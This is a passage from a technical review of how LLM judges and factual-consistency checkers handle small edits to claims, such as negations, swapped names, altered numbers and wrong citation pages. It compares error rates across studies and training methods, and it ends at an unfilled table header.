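These false-support rates are far lower than GPT-4's on SummEdits, and the models still accepted nearly all the supported claims. Five of the seven mislabelled at most 6% of the entity swaps. On average the models did worse on entity swaps than on reversed outcomes, but gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B account for nearly all the difference. The other five averaged about 96% accuracy on both.

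The gap between contradicted and absent claims is more consistent. Every model accepted absent claims more often, though the difference is negligible for Gemini 3 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B shows the gap most clearly, recognizing 98% of the reversed outcomes but only 45% of the missing details and 24% of the "phantom citations", which add a relevant precedent that the decision never cites. Absent claims don't conflict with the source, so a judge looking for a conflict finds none, as with the changed year in the Smith example.

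Another method attributes the majority's holding to a dissenting judge, or the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b each mislabelled 23% of these claims. Every word of such a claim appears in the decision, and the model has to identify whose opinion a passage belongs to. Swapping speakers in a news report creates the same problem.

Gemini 3 Flash's lead is somewhat suspect because Demir and Canbaz used the model to extract the example notes from real briefs, and apparently also to write the claims. The labels record what the generating model was told to produce, so a judge that interprets a decision as the generator does has an advantage whenever that interpretation is debatable.

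Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several judges, because most errors were shared by no more than two models. Only eight claims were mislabelled by all seven models, and 158 (4.7%) by at least four, so a majority vote would be right at least 95% of the time. That is not clearly better than Gemini 3 Flash alone, which was right 97% of the time.

### The right case and the wrong page

*Is this Citation on Point?* tested stronger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by changing the source instead of the claim. It used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from lawyers' briefs. Each prompt contained the passage with one citation marked and the text of the cited page (or of the whole document if the citation gave no page number). The model answered yes or no and gave a reason.

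Replacing the cited case with an unrelated one fooled the models at most 7% of the time. Replacing it with another case cited nearby in the same opinion fooled them 7–26% of the time. The hardest change kept the case and altered only the page number, so that the model received a page on a related subject that usually didn't support the claim:

| Model | Opinions: valid citations accepted | Opinions: wrong page accepted | Briefs: valid citations accepted | Briefs: wrong page accepted |
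|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 39.4% | 49.2% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 84.4% | 51.5% | 85.4% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 86.9% | 40.2% | 85.6% | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 55.7% | 81.4% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.9% | 63.5% | 94.6% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% | 43.7% | 88.1% | 17.3% |

Some of these acceptances may be correct, because a neighbouring page of the same opinion can support the same point. Three legal analysts labelled a sample and agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, so there are too few doubtful labels to explain a false-support rate of 40% or more.

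Claude Opus 4.6 did worst on the wrong pages and best on the valid citations, so either result alone is misleading. Its balanced accuracy on the opinions is 66%, about the same as GPT-5.4's without reasoning and a little above GPT-4o's 63%. GPT-4o accepted the fewest wrong pages of these models on the opinions but also rejected a third of the valid citations.

These rates for wrong pages shouldn't be applied to edited claims, because a wrong page doesn't contain the original sentence for a judge to compare with the falsified version. It shares only the claim's subject and vocabulary. The result is closer to what happens when a claim about one part of a document uses terms from another part.

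No known false-support rates cover negations, names and numbers separately for the strongest models of 2026. PARCEL has no separate group for negations or for changed numbers, and none of its seven models is a flagship from OpenAI or Anthropic. The wrong-page test includes flagships from early 2026 but doesn't edit the claim. Scores from 2023 or 2024 can't substitute for current ones. It also isn't safe to assume that newer models miss fewer edits in every category, since GPT-5.4 without reasoning accepted more wrong pages than GPT-5 on both collections.

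### Background knowledge in place of the source

Demir and Canbaz examined the 27 claims that at least six of their seven models had mislabelled and found a recurring cause. The models evidently used information that was not in the source text. For example, one claim described an appeal from a conviction "involving leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision says only that the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, without describing the offence. That section does concern leaving the scene of such an accident, so the models accepted the claim.

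This case shows that a model judge can supply a missing step from memory without any sign of it in the verdict. A lawyer might well agree with the models here, since anyone can look up the statute. But if the claim had named a different offence, one the model wrongly associated with that section, the model would have accepted the error in the same way.

The GPT-4o-mini experiment by Ramprasad and Wallace, mentioned at the start, tested this habit directly. It used ConflictBank, a dataset that starts from factual claims in Wikipedia and replaces part of each one to make it false. It also provides an altered article that agrees with the false version. Crossing the two kinds of article with the two kinds of claim gives four conditions:

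| Condition | Source | Claim | Does the source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ordinary | true | yes |
| b | altered | false | yes |
| c | ordinary | false | no |
| d | altered | true | no |

A judge that relied only on the source would separate b from d as well as it separates a from c. But GPT-4o-mini's average gap was significantly smaller with the altered sources (p < 0.001), and the unsupported claim scored higher in 3.1% of cases, up from 0.2%.

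To interpret the difference, suppose a claim earns S points if the source supports it and K points if it matches the judge's prior knowledge, plus some random variation. With ordinary sources, supported claims score S + K on average and unsupported claims score 0, a gap of S + K. With altered sources, supported claims score S and unsupported claims score K, because the unsupported claim is now the one that matches the judge's prior knowledge. The gap therefore shrinks by 2K, to S − K.

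If the variation follows a bell curve, the two error rates also give the relative size of S and K. An error rate of 0.2% corresponds to an average gap of 2.88 standard deviations, and an error rate of 3.1% to a gap of 1.87. S is half their sum, or 2.37 standard deviations, and K is half their difference, or 0.51. On these assumptions, GPT-4o-mini weighted its own knowledge about a fifth as heavily as the source.

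The same figures predict how a judge should handle three kinds of edit:

| Edit | Gap between original and edited claim | Chance of ranking the edited claim higher |
|---|---|---|
| A well-known truth becomes a falsehood | S + K | 0.2% |
| A claim about someone unknown, such as Smith, changes | S | 0.9% |
| A claim becomes true in the world but loses the source's support | S − K | 3.1% |

The middle figure is calculated rather than measured, and the calculation assumes a bell curve, which real scores don't follow closely. The altered articles may also have kept traces of the original facts, which would give the true claim some support and exaggerate K. However, the order of the three rows doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Tests of falsifying edits usually use the first kind, which is the easiest.

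The hardest case can easily arise without intent to deceive. Suppose a source from 2015 gives a town's population as 40,000, and a writer copies the sentence but updates the figure to the current 46,000 while keeping the citation. The new claim is true, but the source doesn't support it. If the judge's training data included the current figure, it may mark the claim as supported.

The false-support rate for such edits could be far from 3%. That figure is the rate of wrong rankings, and a judge can rank the two claims correctly and still accept both.

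ConflictBank's altered sources also contradict the true claim, so in the simple model S combines a reward for support with a penalty for contradiction. If the source neither supports nor contradicts the claim, as when an edit adds a correct date that the source omits, there is no penalty, and the judge's knowledge has more influence. The missing details in PARCEL suggest that judges find unsupported claims harder than contradicted ones, although Demir and Canbaz didn't design those details to be true in the world.

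### Reasoning, stricter prompts and checking claim by claim

The clearest evidence on the effect of reasoning comes from GPT-5.4 in the wrong-page test, because only the reasoning setting changed. High reasoning effort cut the model's false-support rate by 11 percentage points on the opinions and by 18 on the briefs. The model also accepted slightly more valid citations in both collections, so it didn't improve simply by being stricter.

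*Is this Citation on Point?* also tested a stricter prompt that told the models to verify support on the cited page itself. With this prompt, the models caught 10–28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in the opinions and 7–36 points more in the briefs, but they also rejected more valid citations. Changing the threshold for rejecting a citation could therefore produce some of the same gain.

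The older results on written explanations are mixed. In the single-answer format, having GPT-4-Turbo explain itself before giving a score cut the share of factual errors it missed from 67% to 54%, but raised the share of harmless rewordings it marked down from 17% to 29%. In the pairwise format, explaining helped with number errors but hurt with facts changed to their opposites, where the share missed rose from 40% to 57%. GPT-4-Turbo also called the two answers equally good less often, but its verdict changed when the answers swapped places in 48 of the 91 pairs, up from 24. Explaining seems to have made it choose a winner more often without making the choice more reliable. On the rule-made edits described earlier, GPT-4 did slightly worse when it reasoned step by step than with plain instructions.

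A model's explanation can also mention an error that its score doesn't reflect. When GPT-4-Turbo judged single answers, it didn't lower its score for 260 factual errors, but its explanation mentioned a mistake in 21 of those cases. A detailed rubric raised the share of errors missed from 54% to 73%. This may be partly because the rubric allowed only scores from 1 to 3, which left little room to deduct points for a wrong date. Widening the scale to 5 points helped slightly.

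Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison for claim-by-claim checking in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, using models from 2024 and 2025. They took 100 questions with reference answers and wrote five versions of each answer, ranging from an accurate paraphrase to one with errors throughout. In an answer about American independence, the first error changes 4 July to 5 August, the next version also changes 1776 to 1781, and by the last version the colonies gain independence from Spain.

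Six language models graded whole answers against the reference. Another method, RAGAS, splits the answer and the reference into single claims, has GPT-4o-mini compare them and combines the verdicts into one score. In a cheaper variant, an open model splits the texts and an entailment model compares the claims. Gharsallah and colleagues correlated each method's scores with the version number of the answer, which runs from 0 for the paraphrase to 4 for the worst version. A correlation of −1 means that the score falls by the same amount with each step.

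The whole-answer judges reached correlations between −0.62 and −0.74, RAGAS reached −0.87, and the variant reached −0.82 or −0.83. Llama 3.3 70B was used in both designs and reached −0.74 as a judge and −0.83 when it only split the text. Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that the claim-by-claim methods detect errors better.

The correlations don't show that. A checker that made no mistakes and answered only yes or no would give the paraphrase 1 and each of the four false versions 0. Its correlation with the version number would be −0.71, no better than that of several of the judges. Methods that count errors, as RAGAS does by design, score better on this measure than a judge that rejects an answer outright because of one wrong date. The comparison also changes two things at once, since in the variant the entailment model gives the verdict instead of the language model.

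Checking each claim in an answer separately can still miss a single edit, because averaging the results into one score, as SummaC does, dilutes the edit's effect. A judge can avoid this by rejecting the whole answer if any claim fails, but it will then reject more accurate answers. If it wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, and these errors are independent, it will reject about 18% of accurate answers that contain ten claims.

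## Control tests with edits that keep the claim true

Suppose a checker ignores the source and rejects every claim that contains "not". If a test creates its false claims by inserting "not" into true sentences without a negation, the checker would reject all of them and accept all the true ones, for a balanced accuracy of 100%. It would wrongly reject a true claim that contains "not", but the test has none. A checker that rejects claims with numbers in an unfamiliar form could score well for the same reason.

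Some of the checkers' apparent success with negation may come from reacting to the word "not" itself rather than to the change in meaning. Negation was the easiest edit to detect in SummEdits and, for most language models, easier than name swaps in the 150-claim test. Entailment models also tend to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

A control edit changes the wording but keeps the meaning. If the source puts Smith in Paris on 12 March 2019, "Smith was not away from Paris on 12 March 2019" is a control for "Smith was not in Paris on 12 March 2019". A checker that responds to the meaning accepts the first sentence and rejects the second.

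### Reading two error rates together

A test with controls gives two error rates: the false-support rate and the share of harmless edits that the checker rejects. The rates in this table are invented:

| | Rejects 5% of harmless edits | Rejects 80% of harmless edits |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts 5% of false edits** | Responds to the change in meaning | Reacts to the edit itself, for example to any "not" |
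| **Accepts 80% of false edits** | Barely reacts to either kind of edit | Relies on something that works against meaning, such as shared words |

The bottom-right checker would do better if its user reversed every verdict. Counting shared words can produce this pattern. In the first Smith example, inserting "not" left 89% of the claim's words matching the source, while the rewording that kept the claim true left only 62.5% matching.

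The top-right and bottom-left checkers both have a balanced accuracy of 57.5% on the edited claims, although one rejects too many claims and the other too few.

It also helps to know what share of unedited true claims the checker rejects. If it rejects 80% of those too, the checker is strict in general, and its rejection of harmless edits doesn't show that the edits had any effect.

A checker that accepts 80% of harmless edits and rejects 80% of false ones may judge both versions of the same claim correctly as little as 60% of the time. To test for consistency, *CONDAQA* (2022), a reading-comprehension test about negation, groups each Wikipedia passage with a paraphrase and with versions that change or remove the negation. A model must answer the same question correctly for every passage in the group.

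### Human corrections and harmless rewrites

Ramprasad and Wallace compared the two kinds of edit using GenAudit, a collection of model-written summaries with human corrections. They chose summaries that contained an error and had a minimally corrected version. They also had a GPT model rewrite summaries without changing the meaning, for example by reordering sentences, simplifying them, substituting synonyms or rephrasing with negations. A good checker's score should rise after a correction and stay about the same after a rewrite.

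The six checkers were QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval, and GPT-4o-mini used as a judge. MiniCheck is a language model fine-tuned on synthetic examples of claim checking, and UniEval has a language model answer yes-or-no questions about a text.

QuestEval's scores barely responded to the corrections, and Ramprasad and Wallace report no increase for SummaC-Conv either. A correction reverses a falsifying edit, so these checkers would probably miss many falsifying edits too. UniEval and AlignScore responded to corrections but were also too sensitive to harmless changes. The GPT-4o-mini judge was best at distinguishing corrections from harmless changes, although negation affected its scores slightly.

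MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to rewrites that used negation. In one example, a summary says the author was wrong about the day of an exam, and the rewrite says the author didn't realise the exam was not on the day they had in mind. The meaning is the same, but the reader has to combine two negations to see it.

Empty phrases inflated most checkers' scores, much as irrelevant sentences from the source did. Ramprasad and Wallace added phrases such as "the document discusses", or a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document. Scores from SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck rose by about 0.1 to 0.15 points, roughly as much as for a real correction, but the judge's scores hardly changed.

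The experiment shows what changes a checker's score, but not how often checkers reject true claims after harmless edits. The rewrites appear to start from the uncorrected summaries, which were already false. If so, a lower score for a negated rewrite is a sign of instability, but the checker would still be right to reject that rewrite.

The negated rewrites also don't isolate a bias against the word "not", because a checker may instead have trouble combining two negations. A simpler control would use only one negation. For example, if the source says that Smith missed the meeting, the claim could be that Smith did not attend it.

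The judge may also have had an advantage. According to the paper's main text, GPT-4 wrote the rewrites, but according to the appendix it was GPT-4o-mini, the same model as the judge. A model may be more likely to accept its own phrasing. The judge did well on this test, but it still has the weakness seen in the ConflictBank experiment, where background knowledge influenced its scores.

### Negated rewording in long documents

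Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein applied the same idea to much longer sources in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025). They used 351 summaries of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, 260 summaries of science-fiction stories and 100 answers based on several computer-science papers. GPT-4o produced seven versions of each text: a paraphrase, a simpler version, a shorter one, one with synonyms, one with a smaller vocabulary, one with "logically equivalent" negations, and one with an unrelated sentence from the source.

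Most of the checkers can't process such long sources at once. For each summary sentence, Mujahid and colleagues found the most similar source sentences, scored the summary sentence against each one together with its neighbours, and kept the highest score. They averaged these scores over the summary. MiniCheck, which accepts longer inputs, received the full document.

The table shows average scores. It includes the paraphrases for the legal summaries because they had a large effect there:

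| Checker | Legal: original | Legal: paraphrased | Legal: negated | Fiction: original | Fiction: negated | Research: original | Research: negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
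| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Mujahid and colleagues found that MiniCheck and UniEval were the most stable checkers under the other rewrites, but lost about half of their scores when claims were rewritten as logically equivalent negations.

That conclusion depends on the negations being equivalent, which is doubtful. An entailment model compared the rewritten sentences with the original summaries and flagged 54–68% of the sentences in the negated versions as contradictions, compared with at most about 5% for the other six rewrites. Mujahid and colleagues expected a higher rate for negation, since a sentence can look contradictory on its own while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. They caution that their automatic check can't distinguish harmless negations from harmful ones, and that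 people would have to compare the rewrites with the sources to do so.

Some of the negations clearly changed the meaning. In the paper's example, the choice of neural network depends primarily on the physical problem in the original sentence but does not in the "equivalent" version, so a checker should lower its score for that sentence.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter if every flagged sentence really had become false, and a checker gave those sentences zero and left the other scores unchanged. With 56% of the legal sentences flagged, MiniCheck's average would fall from 0.84 to 0.84 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.37. It actually fell to 0.40. UniEval's would fall to 0.36, and it fell to 0.39. In the other two collections, neither checker's average fell more than 0.02 below the calculated figure.

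So the lower scores for negation could be largely correct, or largely wrong if the entailment model that flagged the contradictions is itself oversensitive to "not". AlignScore's averages for fiction and research hardly changed, which could mean that it handled the negations well or that it missed the reversed sentences. Those averages were also so low from the start that they had little room to fall.

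The paraphrases give firmer evidence. The entailment model flagged only 0.4% of the paraphrased legal sentences, and MiniCheck and UniEval scored the paraphrases slightly higher than the originals. But AlignScore fell from 0.52 to 0.38 and SummaC-Conv from 0.33 to 0.21, which suggests that the wording affected their scores.

This partly supports the earlier explanation that SummaC does badly on SummEdits and BUMP because their summaries paraphrase the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found the same weakness in another checker built on an entailment model. That checker scored 0.621 on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of model-written claims, compared with a published 0.750 for MiniCheck, because its entailment model treated paraphrases as unsupported. But SummaC-ZS didn't react to the legal paraphrases, so not every checker of this kind has the weakness.

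The average score can also stay stable while individual scores change, because increases for some summaries cancel decreases for others. When Mujahid and colleagues measured the size of each change regardless of direction, AlignScore was the least stable checker on the legal summaries.

### How often a "harmless" edit changes the meaning

In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) used language models to polish scientific claims or insert a single word, then tested 11 open models that compared the claims with tables and figures. Four researchers reviewed 282 of the edited claims and judged that 81.8% kept the original meaning. They often disagreed about which claims had changed in meaning, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.25, though kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same.

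If those judgements are right, a perfect checker could reject up to 18% of such "harmless" edits. The rate for the GenAudit rewrites is unknown, since Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked them. SummEdits is less prone to this problem because an annotator labelled every edited summary.

The edits in Wu and colleagues' study had little effect on accuracy for most models, but a more cautious tone raised the average probability of calling a claim supported by 0.02 to 0.09 in all 11 models, whether or not the claim was supported. Inserting one cautious word, such as "approximately", also raised this probability for false claims in every model. Some increase is reasonable, because "approximately 46%" commits the writer to less than "46%". But the result suggests that checkers may be slightly more likely to accept a false number with "approximately" in front of it.

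A rejected control can also contain an error that was there before the edit. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a human review of 25 apparent false alarms by LLM judges. In 22, the judge had correctly found an error other than the one under test. Two were labelling mistakes, one was unclear, and none was a confirmed false alarm. Control tests should therefore start from claims that someone has checked against the source.

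### Numbers in words and ranges

Reliable controls are easier to make for numbers, because a program can calculate whether an edit keeps the claim true. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) edited real claims that fact-checkers had rated true or false, and gave language models each claim with its evidence. In one pair of edits, they wrote a number in words, either keeping its value or increasing it by 10%. In another, they replaced a number with a range that either contained the original value or excluded it.

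The table gives both error rates for true claims when the prompt contained no worked examples. The last three rows come from a similar test on the same collection, reported by Aarnes and Setty (2026) in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in several ways.

| Model | Unedited true claims rejected | Words: wrong value accepted | Words: right value rejected | Range: wrong range accepted | Range: right range rejected |
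|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 27% | 20% | 9% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 43% | 7% | 25% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 14% | 23% | 8% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 16% | 20% | 7% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 22% | 14% | 19% | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on unedited claims | 4% | 93% | 4% | 91% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B, also trained on random number swaps | 5% | 23% | 5% | 6% | 82% |

The two Qwen models fall in opposite corners of the invented table. The one trained only on unedited claims accepted nearly everything. The one also trained on random number swaps caught 94% of the wrong ranges but rejected 82% of the right ones. Aarnes and Setty suggest that random swaps teach a general "distrust the number" reflex, which they use to explain this model's good results on claims that were false before any edit. The reflex could also explain why it rejected so many right ranges, though they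 don't draw that link. The same model did much better with numbers written as words, so a checker can fall in different corners for different edits.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o also did very well on wrong ranges, but they rejected many right ones too, so some of their success seems to come from a tendency to reject ranges in general. GPT-5 shows little sign of this, because it rejected right ranges only slightly more often than unedited claims. GPT-4o-mini was the best of the first four at accepting right values written in words, but it also accepted 43% of the wrong ones.

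Comparisons between the two studies are less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash was in both, and it rejected 56% of the correct ranges in the earlier test but only 26% in the later one. GPT-5.4 Pro's lower rate may therefore be due as much to a change in the test as to a better model. The labels also record fact-checkers' verdicts, so the evidence supplied may not fully support some of the rejected true claims.

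Controls can also show whether a new prompt improves a checker or only makes it stricter. In the earlier study, Aarnes and Setty added examples of edited claims to the prompt. The larger Qwen3-32B then accepted 26% of the wrong values written in words, down from 41%, but it rejected 27% of the right ones, up from 14%. Its balanced accuracy on these edits rose only from 72% to 73%, so nearly all of the gain in detection came from rejecting more claims, both true and false.

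## Experiments that train checkers on edited claims

FactCC's training data contained no antonym edits, and the checker was poor at detecting them. Retraining a checker with the missing kinds of edits works well for those kinds, but helps much less with others. In two experiments, training made a checker accept more false claims of a kind that was absent from its training data.

### Adding antonyms to FactCC's training data

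Chen and colleagues trained one version of FactCC on half of its original data and another on the same half plus 34,912 new examples. They made the new examples with the AdvFact rules for antonyms, numbers and names, and with a fourth rule, "pruning", which deletes a clause or a prepositional phrase and leaves the claim true.

They report that the half contained 50 million examples. That is probably a hundred times too high, since Kryściński and colleagues generated a total of only about a million. If the correct figure is about 500,000, the new examples made up about 7% of the training data instead of less than 0.1%.

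The table shows the accuracy of the two versions, without and then with the new examples:

| Claims | Unedited | Antonym | Number | Name | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentences | 78.2 → 77.1% | 27.4 → 86.0% | 60.3 → 90.2% | 80.3 → 87.7% | 75.0 → 80.0% |
| Reference summaries | 54.2 → 58.1% | 48.1 → 81.0% | 66.2 → 86.2% | 78.9 → 83.4% | 53.9 → 61.4% |
| FactCC test claims | 88.3 → 88.1% | 9.0 → 80.5% | 52.2 → 87.0% | 82.1 → 87.3% | 86.1 → 96.7% |
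| QAGS-C summaries | 82.7 → 85.3% | 16.0 → 80.0% | 54.6 → 88.8% | 79.0 → 84.2% | 83.5 → 97.7% |
| RankTe summaries | 90.1 → 91.4% | 13.2 → 79.8% | 59.9 → 84.6% | 82.5 → 87.1% | 83.2 → 96.7% |
| XSum summaries | 65.4 → 69.9% | 46.8 → 81.0% | 79.8 → 90.4% | 83.3 → 90.4% | 50.9 → 45.8% |

On the FactCC test claims, accuracy rose from 8.96% to 80.45% for antonym edits and from 52.23% to 86.99% for number edits. Accuracy on the unedited claims fell from 88.27% to 88.07%, or by one claim in 503. Training on the new examples raised accuracy on all but three of the 30 sets: the unedited source sentences, the unedited FactCC test claims and the pruned XSum summaries. On the XSum set, the checker got six fewer of the 118 claims right.

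With the new training examples, FactCC's balanced accuracy on source sentences and their antonym versions rose from 53% to 82%. By the bounds used earlier, its false-support rate for number edits on source sentences was 27–48% without the new examples and at most 12% with them. FactCC also accepted more of the pruned claims on five of the six sets, so it did not simply become stricter.

Every edited claim in the test comes from one of the four rules that produced the new training examples, so the test doesn't measure whether FactCC can handle a new kind of edit. The results do show that it can apply what it learned to claims from other sources, including summaries written by models.

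A third version of FactCC gives some evidence on that. Chen and colleagues added human-written reference summaries to the half-sized training set, plus false versions of them made by the original FactCC rules. The extra training made FactCC accept more paraphrases. It accepted 78% of the unedited reference summaries, up from 54%, but also 73% of the versions with a word replaced by its antonym, up from 52%. Training on more of the original edits barely helped it distinguish true summaries from antonym versions.

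When Chen and colleagues added antonyms and their other new edits to the training data as well, FactCC accepted 75% of the true summaries and only 17% of the antonym versions. (An appendix table suggests that the third version had already seen some antonym examples, but its scores make that unlikely.)

### Misspelt names and missing commas

AlignScore gave 0.9907 to the true claim that Archduchess Marie Louise was 18 years old when she married Napoleon. The score fell too little, to 0.9650, when "Marie Louise" was changed to "Mari Louze". AlignScore was also too sensitive to a missing comma. It gave 0.9812 to a claim that the typical elevations of the Blue Ridge Mountains are "2,000 ft", but only 0.0214 to the same claim with "2000 ft".

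Wang and colleagues built a checker called LIM-RA to correct both faults. They cleaned AlignScore's training data, kept about a tenth of it, and replaced RoBERTa with DeBERTa, another language model of similar size. They then added about 40,000 examples based on edits by Mistral-7B:

- For names, Mistral altered a person or organisation in a supported claim, which made the claim false.
- For numbers, it either changed the value, as in "22 June 1990" to "22 July 1990", or kept the value and changed its form, as in "2001" to "two thousand and 1".

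LIM-RA gave the Marie Louise claim 0.9542 before the edit and 0.4381 after it, and "2000 ft" scored 0.8621. Wang and colleagues also trained LIM-A, the same model without the edited examples, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the edits from that of the cleaner data. The figures are AUCs:

| Checker | Edited names | Edited numbers | SummEdits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 64.3% | 86.4% | 80.6% |
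| LIM-A (no edited examples) | 64.0% | 88.0% | 84.4% |
| LIM-RA | 84.8% | 91.8% | 84.6% |

The edited examples raised the AUC on names by about 21 points, but the prompt told Mistral to change "one or two letters" of each name, and its examples include "Abrahem Lincoln" and "Wileshark" (for Wireshark, a computer program). Most readers would read these as typos and consider the claim supported. "Dee Smyth" for "Dee Smith" is more debatable, since that could be someone else. AlignScore's 64.3% therefore measures its tolerance of misspellings more than whether it would accept the wrong person.

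LIM-RA could also have learned to recognise misspelt names without comparing them to the source. "Abrahem Lincoln" looks wrong whatever the source contains. The training and test edits come from the same prompt, so this shortcut would help on the test. A useful control would be a true claim about someone whose name has an unusual spelling.

The number edits are better evidence, because "22 July" is plainly a different date from "22 June" and the set includes changes of form that keep the meaning. Training on them also produced a much smaller gain, just under four points.

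SummEdits is the best test of whether training on edited claims helps with other edits, because GPT-3.5 wrote the benchmark's edits and most of them change an entity or phrase. Adding the edited examples to LIM-RA's training data raised its AUC on SummEdits by only 0.2 points. Nearly all of its advantage over AlignScore on this benchmark came from the cleaner data and the different base model.

On SummaC's benchmark of ordinary summaries, the average rises by 0.7 points, from 86.9% for LIM-A to 87.6%. The published gain is larger because LIM-A's average is given as 86.0%, which doesn't match its five scores.

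### Changing the source instead of the claim

In training data of this kind, only the false claims contain a falsifying edit, so a checker can learn to spot traces of editing. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) avoided this problem in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* by keeping the claim the same and changing the evidence.

The VitaminC dataset uses revisions to Wikipedia. In one revision, an editor updated the sales figure for the Toyota Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence refutes a claim that sales exceeded 5 million, and the new one supports it. Where they could, annotators also wrote a second claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes. The same claim therefore appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a checker cannot infer the label from the claim's wording alone.

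Annotators found a factual change in 35% of about 305,000 revised sentences. The claims written for these revisions produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Another 163,180 pairs came from FEVER, an older fact-checking dataset, after annotators rewrote its evidence to reverse the verdict.

A classifier trained on FEVER alone changed its verdict in 56% of cases when Schuster and colleagues gave it the same claim with contrasting evidence. Training that included VitaminC raised this to 86%. A model that gives the same verdict for both pieces of evidence must be wrong about one of them, but a changed verdict can also be wrong.

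Training on VitaminC also raised accuracy by 10% on adversarial fact-checking tests and by 6% on adversarial entailment tests, so some of the benefit extended beyond the dataset's own revisions. These figures don't show separate results for names, numbers and negations. But SummaC, whose entailment model had VitaminC in its training data, still did little better than chance on SummEdits.

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a checker that also learns from changes to the source. To make a training example, GPT-3.5 splits a claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only when combined, and it puts all the sentences into a document. For the claim "Smith took a train to Paris", the two sentences might be "Smith caught the nine o'clock train" and "The nine o'clock train went to Paris." GPT-4 then writes a new document without one of the sentences, so that the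 claim is unsupported. A second method removes sentences from documents written by people.

These methods produced 14,000 synthetic examples. The training data also included 21,000 examples from ANLI, an entailment dataset, chosen because earlier models had got them wrong. The synthetic examples train a checker to notice missing support, which should help it catch a changed year or an extrinsic name swap. Their effect on catching an inserted "not" is harder to predict.

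*MiniCheck* reports an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. AlignScore rose to 72.7% after further training on the 14,000 synthetic examples. But LLM-AggreFact deliberately excludes claims with inserted errors, so these gains don't measure how well the checker handles small edits. The checker's lower scores for supposedly harmless negations, discussed earlier, are also inconclusive.

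*SynClaimEval* (2025) compared training only on "unverifiable" errors, which are claims the source can't confirm, with training on a wider mix of errors. The mix generally gave better results across models and benchmarks. The one exception was a Qwen model on the framework's own benchmark.

### A new author for the same errors

Bai and colleagues trained InFi-Checker on 15,660 examples, made with the same nine methods of writing errors as their benchmark. The methods include the edits described earlier and one that merges two sentences so that one person gets credit for another's actions. InFi-Checker has to quote the relevant evidence, name the type of error, explain it and correct it.

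On the paper's own benchmark, training raised the share of claims that Qwen3-8B categorized correctly from 48% to 92%, averaged over the six error types and supported claims. Accuracy rose from 52% to 92% on entity errors and from 62% to 88% on supported claims.

Bai and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write a new set of errors to test whether InFi-Checker had just learned the style of the models that wrote the original ones. The trained Qwen model's average fell from 92% to 82%. The best model without this training scored 45%, compared with 65% for the best such model on the original benchmark, so the new errors were probably harder for all the models. Bai and colleagues conclude that InFi-Checker learned the logic of the errors rather than one model's style. The result supports transfer to errors written by a different model, but DeepSeek used the same nine methods, so the new set contained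 no new types of error.

Performance fell further on FRANK, a collection of real errors in summaries. When the categories were reduced to a yes-or-no verdict, the trained Qwen model had a balanced accuracy of 93% on its own benchmark and 77% on FRANK, where GPT-5 scored about the same. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that InFi-Checker may miss errors outside its list of types.

They also tested two other 2025 checkers trained on synthetic data. FactCG builds its training examples using knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. ClearCheck is trained on several tasks and can reason before it answers. On six collections of unedited claims, FactCG had an average macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the supported and unsupported classes) of 80.3% and ClearCheck 79.4%, compared with 80.5% for AlignScore, 81.4% for MiniCheck and 83.7% for the trained Qwen model. These averages don't measure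 how well any of the five handles unfamiliar edits.

### Leaving one edit out of training

The direct way to test transfer is to train a checker on several kinds of edit and test it on one that was left out. Aarnes and Setty did this with Qwen3-8B and six kinds of number edit. Three were the words, ranges and random swaps described earlier. The other three were writing "about" before a right or wrong value, inverting the value, and replacing its digits with "#". They call the inverted values "negation", though no "not" is inserted.

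The table compares the untrained model with one trained on the other five edits and one trained on all six. All the claims were true before the edit:

| Edit | Wrong version accepted: untrained | Edit left out | All six | Right version rejected: untrained | Edit left out | All six |
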